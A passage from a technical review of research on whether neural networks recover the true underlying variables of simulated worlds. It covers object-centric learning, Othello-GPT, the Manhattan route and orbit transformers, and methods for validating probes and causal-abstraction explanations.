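The Tetrominoes score for Slot Attention excludes one of the five runs, in which the model split the images into stripes instead of pieces. That run had a much higher reconstruction error, so an experimenter could have spotted it without the true masks. This is an advantage over disentanglement, where experimenters couldn't tell from the training error which runs had succeeded.

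These scores ignore background pixels, as was usual at the time, so they don't penalize a mask that extends past an object's outline into the background. Slot Attention typically spread a plain background across all its slots. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the method rarely confuses two objects, but they don't show that it finds the objects' exact outlines.

Colour makes the task easier in some scenes. With white sprites on black, where overlapping shapes merge into one blob, Slot Attention scored only 69.4, but on greyscale CLEVR6 it still reached 98.5. In another experiment, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues trained the network to list the properties of each object rather than to reproduce the image. Its attention still followed individual objects, with a score of 78.0 on scenes of up to ten objects. The same objects emerged under two different training goals, as the convergence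 claim predicts. But both networks had slots, as did IODINE and MONet, and the baseline did far worse. By using slots, the experimenters had built in the idea that a scene consists of separate, interchangeable things.

In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) described Slot Attention as still the leading approach, but they found existing versions too sensitive to low-level features and proposed additions that supply information about meaning. *QASA* (2026) adapts the number of slots, which experimenters had fixed by hand in most earlier versions. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes some systems that reconstruct the features of a large pretrained image network instead of pixels, and some that require each slot to follow the same object through a video. Pretrained features help with natural images, but they make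 for a weaker test of convergence because the learner no longer starts from low-level data alone.

### When objects are provably identifiable

The impossibility theorem also applies to scenes with several objects, so any success must depend on assumptions. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found a set of assumptions that is sufficient in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They assume that the hidden numbers describing a scene fall into groups, one for each object, and that an ideal observer could recover all the numbers from the image. They also assume two conditions on how the program draws the scene.

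*Compositionality* means that each pixel depends on at most one object. *Irreducibility* means that an object can't be divided into two parts that depend on separate information. To make this exact, Brady and colleagues use a Jacobian, like the one for the particle clusters, that records how each pixel responds to each hidden number. The rank of this table is the number of independent ways in which the pixels can vary. For every division of an object's pixels into parts S₁ and S₂, irreducibility requires

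rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

For example, a ball might be described by two numbers, its horizontal position and its brightness. If both numbers affect each half of the ball, each half has rank 2. The whole ball also has rank 2, which is less than 2 + 2, so it counts as one object. If a group of four numbers described two separate balls, the pair would have rank 4, which equals 2 + 2, so the group would fail the condition.

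Under the theorem, a learner will put each object in its own slot if it can reconstruct every scene exactly, has as many internal variables as the scene has hidden numbers, and uses only one slot to draw each pixel. The slot can still encode the object's properties in any smooth, invertible way, so the theorem guarantees that the learner will separate objects, but not that it will separate factors such as colour within them.

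The proof depends on the slots' limited size. Suppose there are two objects with three hidden numbers each, and the learner has two slots that hold three numbers each. If the learner uses each slot to draw half of the first object, and each half depends on all three of that object's numbers, both slots are full and have no room for the second object.

Unlike most earlier results, the theorem doesn't require independent factors. A coffee cup in a scene makes a table more likely, but the two still count as separate objects if every combination of their properties is possible. Irreducibility resembles redundancy in that the parts of an object must share some information, but it is weaker because no single part has to contain all the information about the object.

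Brady and colleagues tested the theorem with 180 small networks on artificial data that met the drawing conditions. Networks separated the objects well when they came closest to reconstructing the data exactly and drawing each output from a single slot, whether or not the objects' properties were correlated. Roughly the same pattern held for Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four sprites. These networks had 16 numbers per slot for sprites with five properties, and their slots also contained information about other sprites, which the decoder apparently ignored. A network can therefore score well on segmentation even when its slots mix information about several objects.

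Transparent and reflective surfaces break compositionality because they let two objects affect the same pixel, and the theorem doesn't fully cover objects that overlap. Even CLEVR's shiny solids are outside its scope, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the high scores on that dataset. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* that the learned slots also work for new combinations of familiar objects, given suitable decoders and a further consistency requirement.

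### Factors that the task picks out

Labels can identify factors that images alone cannot. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles, and we subtract its average activity for red circles from its average activity for red squares, then do the same for blue. If the two differences point in the same direction, the network represents shape independently of colour, which neuroscientists call an *abstract* representation. The cosine of the angle between the differences measures this, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction and 0 meaning they are at right angles.

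In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to output several yes-or-no labels. They assumed equally many examples of every combination of labels, a small penalty on large weights, and inputs that are either unrelated to one another or already partly arranged like the labels. They proved that every optimal solution has a cosine of exactly 1 for each label with the ReLU activation function. The same holds for a broad range of other activation functions in the limit of very wide networks.

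The networks match in their directions but not in their individual neurons. In the ReLU networks, each active neuron responds to a single label, but in networks whose activation functions treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, a neuron generally responds to a mixture of labels. Someone who compared these networks neuron by neuron would therefore conclude that they had learned different things.

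The networks also agree because they share a task. If the labels were instead "is it a square?" and "is it a red square or a blue circle?", they would still divide the images into four equal classes, so the theorem would apply just as well with unrelated inputs. The network would give the second label its own direction, and its colour directions for squares and circles would point opposite ways. Learners with the same labels therefore converge here on whatever variables the labels define, whether or not those variables are natural.

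Real training may also stop short of the ideal solution. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated how the cosine changes during training in simplified linear networks. Let ν be the strength of the shape–colour interaction, the part of the data in which the effect of shape depends on colour, divided by the strength of the plain shape signal. With one hidden layer, the final cosine is

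α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out))/(1 + √(ν_in ν_out)),

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out the targets. If ν_in = 1 and ν_out = 0.04, the square root is 0.2 and the cosine is 0.67. With eight hidden layers, the formula for deep networks gives 0.89 in the last layer, because the targets count for more. Clean labels for shape and colour have ν_out = 0, which gives a cosine of 1 at any depth.

The size of the initial weights affects the path to this final value, but not the value itself. As long as the shape signal dominates, the value in networks with small initial weights comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time before declining. In networks with large initial weights, it hardly exceeds the final value. If training stops at a fixed time, two networks with the same design and data can therefore represent shape to different degrees.

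Yang and colleagues tested these predictions with small convolutional networks on a task built from 3D Shapes, using 20 random seeds. Larger initial weights lowered the peak cosine, and deeper networks ended with a higher cosine. Within an eight-layer network, the cosine rose from layer to layer. According to their theory, a probe that learns to recognise shape from red objects makes more mistakes on blue ones when the cosine is lower, so an experimenter could find the same planted variable in two networks but be able to use it reliably in only one.

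## Orbits and board games: good prediction with and without the known state

Several groups have come close to running Wentworth's convergence experiment by training transformers on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits. In each case a program tracks the full state, such as the discs on a board, and the network sees only a sequence of moves or positions. All the networks learned to predict their sequences well, but the known state was much easier to find in some than in others.

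### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but you have to replay the game to find out who owns them.

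In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols with random initial codes, so nothing in the input showed that C4 lies next to C5, or even that there was a board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

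In these random games, the board and the player to move summarise the past exactly, so mediation holds between past and future.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The trained network seemed to represent the board in a form that linear probes could not read well.

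To test whether the network used this encoding of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the internal activity in small steps until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal and missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach.

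### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model's representation of the board had looked nonlinear because of how the discs were labelled. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" otherwise. A linear probe for these labels was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white.

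Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *a* be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *p* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *a* × *p* = +1. Suppose a linear probe computes *ua* + *vp* + *w* and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. The two black cases give *u* + *v* + *w* and −*u* − *v* + *w*. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2*w*, must be too. The results for the two white cases also add up to 2*w*, but that sum must be negative, which is a contradiction. A network can therefore store *a* and *p* perfectly even though no linear probe can recover colour from them. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that classified empty squares correctly and disc colours at chance would be right about 76% of the time, which is roughly how well the linear probes did.

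The network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", which suits the rules better than the experimenters' original division into black and white. A legal move traps "their" discs between "mine" whichever colour is moving, so one rule covers both players. Anyone who had stopped at the linear probe for black and white would have reported that the network failed to recover the board state.

With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single direction to the activity in each layer. This left 0.10 errors after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after erasing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the edits.

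A probe might still score well by reading only who placed each disc and ignoring captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore used a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

The network's internal board explains only part of its behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since the remaining empty squares are increasingly likely to be legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in endgames, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

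Other networks also learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, and found highly similar board features in all of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites an earlier finding that even single-layer transformers develop a linear code for the board, and that this code is stronger in deeper transformers. This is good evidence that different models converge on similar representations of the board, though only among transformers.

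### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gives a starting point and a destination, then a list of directions such as north or south-west. The state is the destination and the current intersection, which is one of 4,580. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks.

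All three did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence that a learner tracks the board. Connect Four could be played with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because most columns would still have room.

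Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. In their compression test, they took two routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, and checked whether continuations likely after one were also likely after the other. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They put the intersections in their true places and traced 6,400 generated routes, using real streets wherever these fitted. When a turn was illegal, their program added a street to whichever nearby intersection let the rest of the route continue longest. Even for the random-walk network, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate,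 and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Detours caused further failures. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network was affected much less. But when they replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid.

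In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activity at each intersection and used these averages to locate the taxi on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, the location was correct at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a turn, a probe identified the correct next intersection in 89% of cases. They also replaced the code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection, one turn away from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then predicted the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. When they used the code for a random intersection instead, the network predicted that turn in only 8%.

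According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns mainly because it stops tracking its position correctly. Its codes for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Long rides that are still far from the destination are very rare in training. On these rides, the code for the true position weakens, and the code for a wrong intersection can dominate. When the researchers strengthened the correct code after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

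They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network represented the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. A low compression score therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the state. In the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route, though, the internal evidence was also poor, with fewer than a fifth of intersections reaching the 90% standard.

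### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, gave every bin its own symbol, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

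In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To find out whether the network relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues tested how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Make 100 small datasets in which the outputs depend only on the true state. For orbits, each output is a linear function of the masses, positions and velocities. For Othello, every board gets a random label, 0 or 1.
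2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that its training continues on the new task.
3. Use every copy to predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the predictions are across the 100 copies.
5. Compare the result with that of a simple model that receives the true state directly.

For example, two Othello games can reach the same board through different orders of moves. The board's label varies from one dataset to another, but a learner that generalises from the board will always make the same prediction for both games, while one that relies on the order of moves often won't.

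The orbit network did badly on this test. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which follows the law

F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

After training on 1% of the force vectors in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. It was also fine-tuned to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Symbolic regression, an automatic search for formulas, was used to summarise these predictions and gave a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass, which was at most a thousandth of the Sun's, this formula is practically a constant, 0.54. With a model that received the true state, symbolic regression found Newton's law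 every time.

This was a demanding test because a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so even a perfect predictor couldn't work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but the resulting law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

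### Did the network lack the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argued that fine-tuning had destroyed what it was supposed to measure. In their replication, a linear probe could read the force from the unaltered network with a correlation of 0.91 on orbits outside the range of the training data, but only 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The later layers had lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. Internò and colleagues blamed the fine-tuning data, in which all the stars had the same mass.

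Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a supernova simulation that none of them predicted well. For internal energy, a linear probe gave a correlation of about 0.2, while fine-tuning gave 0.71.

Their result weakens the claim that the orbit network learned nothing about force, but it doesn't show that the network learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained. The formula they extracted from the probe's output did contain a 1/r² term, and a remainder they treated as noise.

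In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in the network's design. Because the network uses a separate symbol for each of 7,000 bins, it has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together. In the original network, a linear read-out of the coordinates from the symbols' codes reached an R² of only 0.86, which is too rough to give accurate distances.

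Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, around a star of fixed mass, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew away, so they added random noise to the inputs during training to make the networks more robust. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

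| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, a network has to work out the acceleration, because for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its speed and acceleration are also 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of 0.2 ago and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) at the next step. Its acceleration towards the Sun adds (−0.04, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimals. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive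 to noise.

Liu and colleagues treat the ellipse as curve-fitting and the force as real physical insight. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the ellipse is arguably the better answer. Its size and orientation are conserved quantities, of the kind other researchers have recovered with purpose-built methods, and they help predict the planet's position far into the future, whereas the force changes from moment to moment. A network that had found these long-range variables would still fail a test that accepts only force. It is unclear whether the original orbit network had found them, because Liu and colleagues probed for ellipses only in their own networks.

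### Random and purposeful data

In both Othello and the street maps, networks trained on random behaviour recovered the state much better than those trained on purposeful behaviour. Li and colleagues had also trained a version of Othello-GPT on championship games, and Vafa and colleagues tested both versions in their street-map study. The table's middle column shows the compression score. The last column shows the share of distinguishing continuations that a network gets right, which measures how well it separates different states.

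| Training data | Same state | Different states |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The random datasets were also much larger, which could be part of the explanation. It is probably not the main part, because the network trained on routes with traffic was given about ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes and did no better overall. Random behaviour reaches the same state in many ways and leaves it in every legal direction, so training on it does more to make a network treat different histories as equivalent. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so a network trained on such routes has no examples of recovering from one.

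A network can also predict the next move without the whole state, since many states allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the Othello board, its incorrect boards often still had the correct set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found that Manhattan intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. During training, the legal turns could be read from the codes before the exact intersection could.

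The inductive bias probe gave poor results for Othello too. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. These results are compatible with the editing experiments, which show that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict legal moves, because fine-tuning on a new task can draw on anything else in the network's activity, including the order of the moves.

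A network may compute the full state because it helps with later predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this with "myopic" training, which optimises the network's computations at each move only for predicting the next move, not for their usefulness later in the game. The board was much harder to read from the myopic Othello network than from a normally trained one. The myopic network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so poorer training overall may partly explain why its board was harder to read.

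## How to tell that a learner has recovered the variable

The dispute over the orbit network was partly about whether to trust a linear probe or the inductive bias probe. Experimenters have used at least five criteria across the simulated worlds, and a learner can meet any one of them without having recovered the variable. From weakest to strongest, they are the right number of variables, correlation with the known macrovariable, decoding by a probe, agreement up to relabelling, and the right behaviour under intervention.

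### Counts and correlations

A learner can easily get the number of variables right by accident, as with θ and θ² for a pendulum. If the experimenter fixes the number in advance, as with the single bottleneck variable in SciNet's collision test, a correct number is no evidence that the learner has recovered the variable.

Correlation can mislead when the samples are too alike. On a large Ising grid at T = 1.6, the magnetization is close to either +0.98 or −0.98, so any single spin matches the majority 99% of the time. A learner that merely copied the top left spin would have a correlation of 0.98 with the magnetization without averaging any spins. Samples from a wider range of temperatures make the copying detectable, because the learner's correlation would be only about 0.65 over the 14 temperatures that Wang used.

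### Probes, control tasks and untrained networks

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a network's activity if that activity preserves everything about the input.

Hewitt and Liang invented the *control task* to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They were probing ELMo, an early language network, for parts of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The probe has to memorise these labels because grammar doesn't help predict them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

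| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real labels but differ in the control column. For grammatical links between words, a probe with a large hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Parts of speech were slightly easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but selectivity was higher in the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe used relevant structure or spurious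 features.

The control has to test for the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when the experimenters insert it elsewhere. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. For Othello, the corresponding control is the board on which no disc ever changes colour.

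Control tasks can also penalise a good representation. They assume that the network's activity doesn't make the random labels easy to learn, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where that assumption seems to fail. Its probe scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points less than on real ones, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The same could happen with the Manhattan map if an experimenter gave each of the 4,580 intersections a random label, because a flexible probe could easily learn those labels from a network with a distinct code for every intersection.

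Another baseline is an untrained network of the same design, as in the grammar and Othello experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper similarly shows that a simple probe of BERT, a language network, can tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance even when the network's weights are random. Random weights can preserve information about the words in a review, which the probe can use to predict whether the review is positive.

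Beating an untrained network is therefore a more meaningful standard than beating chance. The paper also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks and with networks in which only one block has random weights, to find where a representation comes from.

### Agreement up to relabelling

If the known variables have no natural order, an experimenter can pair each with a different learned variable so that the correlations are as high as possible, then average those correlations. An average of 1 means that every known variable has its own learned counterpart, up to scale and sign.

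But mixtures also score well. In the earlier example of size and brightness, each rotated variable has a correlation of 0.71 with each true factor, so the best pairing averages 0.71 even though neither variable is size or brightness. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, measured this in simulated systems with three or six hidden factors. Their learner averaged between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the system. When they scrambled the factors with random rotations, the scores were still between 0.58 and 0.70. A score of 0.7 could therefore mean almost no agreement on the individual factors.

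The experimenter also has to decide which recodings of a variable count as harmless. A change of units for temperature is harmless. But if any reversible recoding is allowed, a complete list of particle positions and velocities counts as a match for every other complete description of the gas, and a learner could pass without summarising anything.

### Interventions, and maps that match too much

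Interventions test whether a variable does its job. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. They also give a small neural network that computes the same output. Two of its hidden units are

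max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both units are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so this pair should correspond to B₁. To check, we first run the network on 1, 0, 1, 1, where B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so the output is 0. We then run it on 1, 1, 1, 1, where both units are zero, and copy the two zeros into the first run. In the circuit, changing B₁ to 1 changes the output to 1, and the network's output also changes to 1. This swap is an *interchange intervention*, and the share of such swaps that give the same output as the circuit is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

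Passing this test doesn't make B₁ and B₂ the only correct variables. Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that stores B₁ and the final answer instead of B₁ and B₂. B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and the answer agree, so either description translates into the other without error, provided the interventions are translated too.

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so experimenters first train a map that gathers it in one place. They usually restrict this map to a rotation of the activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map matches the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal activity and that some activity in each layer can produce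 every possible output. Roughly, the map can compute the inputs from the activity, run the algorithm on them, and produce activity that makes the network give the right answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The supposed hidden variable was the order in which the names appear. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights when the map was powerful. On a task like Geiger's circuit, accuracy exceeded 80% in an untrained network.

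Two findings suggest how to guard against this. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the network's performance. The sentence map also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training data. This test is easy to run in simulated worlds because the experimenter can generate as many unfamiliar states as needed. Deciding how simple the map must be is harder. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade its complexity against its accuracy, and a strict limit could miss variables that a network encodes in a complicated form.

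### The commuting condition

*Causal abstraction* extends the intervention test from a single output to a whole explanation. It involves a low-level system, a high-level explanation, and a coarse-graining τ from the system's states to the explanation's. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the system if two routes always lead to the same result:

set a variable to *x* in the explanation, then read the other variables = set the system to a low-level state that τ translates to *x*, run it, then translate the result with τ.

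This condition resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for cellular automata, but adds interventions. It must hold for every low-level state that translates to *x*, because otherwise the explanation omits an important difference between those states.

Méloux and colleagues turn the condition into a score, the *Causal Abstraction Error*:

error = average distance between the results of the two routes,

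taken over randomly chosen interventions, some of which change several variables at once. Zero means perfect agreement. Their main addition concerns the low-level variables that the map ignores. By ignoring them, an explanation implies that they have no influence, so the test sometimes overwrites them with random values. Any resulting change in the translated output increases the error.

One of their small systems shows why this is necessary. In the explanation, X sets M and M sets Y, so all three are always equal. The low-level system has matching variables *x*, *m* and *y*, plus two that the map ignores, *a* and *b*. In the sound version *y* = *m*, while in the leaky version

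y = m OR (a XOR b),

where *a* XOR *b* is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Suppose both are normally 0, so that the leak is closed.

| *m* | *a* | *b* | Y in the explanation | *y* in the leaky system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter who changes only *x* and *m* while *a* and *b* stay at 0 will never detect the leak, and switching *a* and *b* on together doesn't reveal it either. If the experimenter sets *m*, *a* and *b* at random, *a* and *b* differ half the time and *m* is 0 half the time, so the explanation fails in a quarter of the trials. The chance of missing the leak in 11 trials is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. Trained networks can have backup routes like this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which removing a component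 changes nothing because another pathway compensates.

An explanation can also give the correct output while getting an intermediate step wrong. Another of the small systems computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. A faulty explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3, which gives the same *z* for every *x*. Setting *m* to 6 in both reveals the fault, because the system returns 9 and the explanation returns 7. An interchange intervention doesn't reveal it, because copying *m* from a run with x = 3 sets *m* to 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, and both return 9.

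### Ten systems with broken explanations

For each of their ten simulated systems, Méloux and colleagues broke the accepted explanation in one or more ways, or pushed the system outside the conditions in which that explanation holds.

| System | Low level | Accepted explanation | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 particles that attract and repel | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Raise the density |
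| Predator and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra population equations | Make prey breed 1.5 times as fast in the equations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 wandering particles | Heat equation | Set diffusion to zero |
| Heat in two dimensions | 16 × 16 vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Make diffusion ten times too fast |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins on an 8 × 8 grid | Ising model | Double the coupling |
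| Compiled transformer | Network activity | Program that ranks three numbers | Reverse the ranks |
| Gene network | Gene levels in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Map the wrong cells |
| Adder | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | Replace XOR with OR |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | Replace XOR with OR |
| 6502 processor | Transistors | Logic gates or machine instructions | Hold one bit at 0 |

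One study tested more than thirty metrics. Some, such as squared error and R², compare outputs. Others compare sensitivity to the inputs or measure information, for example through the accuracy of a probe. To pass, a metric had to assign a sound explanation an error of at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a broken one an error of at least 0.15. Only metrics based on causal abstraction reliably separated the two.

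Méloux and colleagues also built six small systems, including the two above, in which the broken explanation looks right unless the experimenter makes a particular kind of intervention. The Causal Abstraction Error detected all six faults. Without its test on ignored variables, it missed the XOR leak and a hidden resource that affects the number of prey. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two.

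For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation almost every time. The gas needed more because its particle simulation gives noisier measurements. Rare errors also take more interventions to find. In transformers compiled to rank longer sequences, Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens in one in ten sequences of ten numbers. Detecting the error took about 2.5 interventions for each number in the sequence. The size of the network mattered only insofar as it affected how rare the error was.

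The gas also shows that the error can measure how far an explanation applies. At low density, the error in calculating pressure from volume and temperature was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which allows for the particles' size and attraction. As the density rose, the ideal gas law became less accurate first, and eventually both failed almost completely. Replacing the temperature T in the ideal gas law with T^α gave an error close to zero at the correct α = 1, about 0.7 at α = 0.5 and about 0.4 at α = 1.5. But the van der Waals equation did slightly worse than the ideal gas law at calculating volume or temperature. Each of these figures comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

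### Checking an explanation and finding one

The Causal Abstraction Error only evaluates an explanation and a map that someone has already proposed, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass. They reduce this risk by assigning each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable, but don't eliminate it. They also use only deterministic explanations, and their choice of systems and faults is open to debate. At most two of the ten main systems have any ignored variables to test, so the evidence for that part of the measure comes mainly from the small constructed examples.

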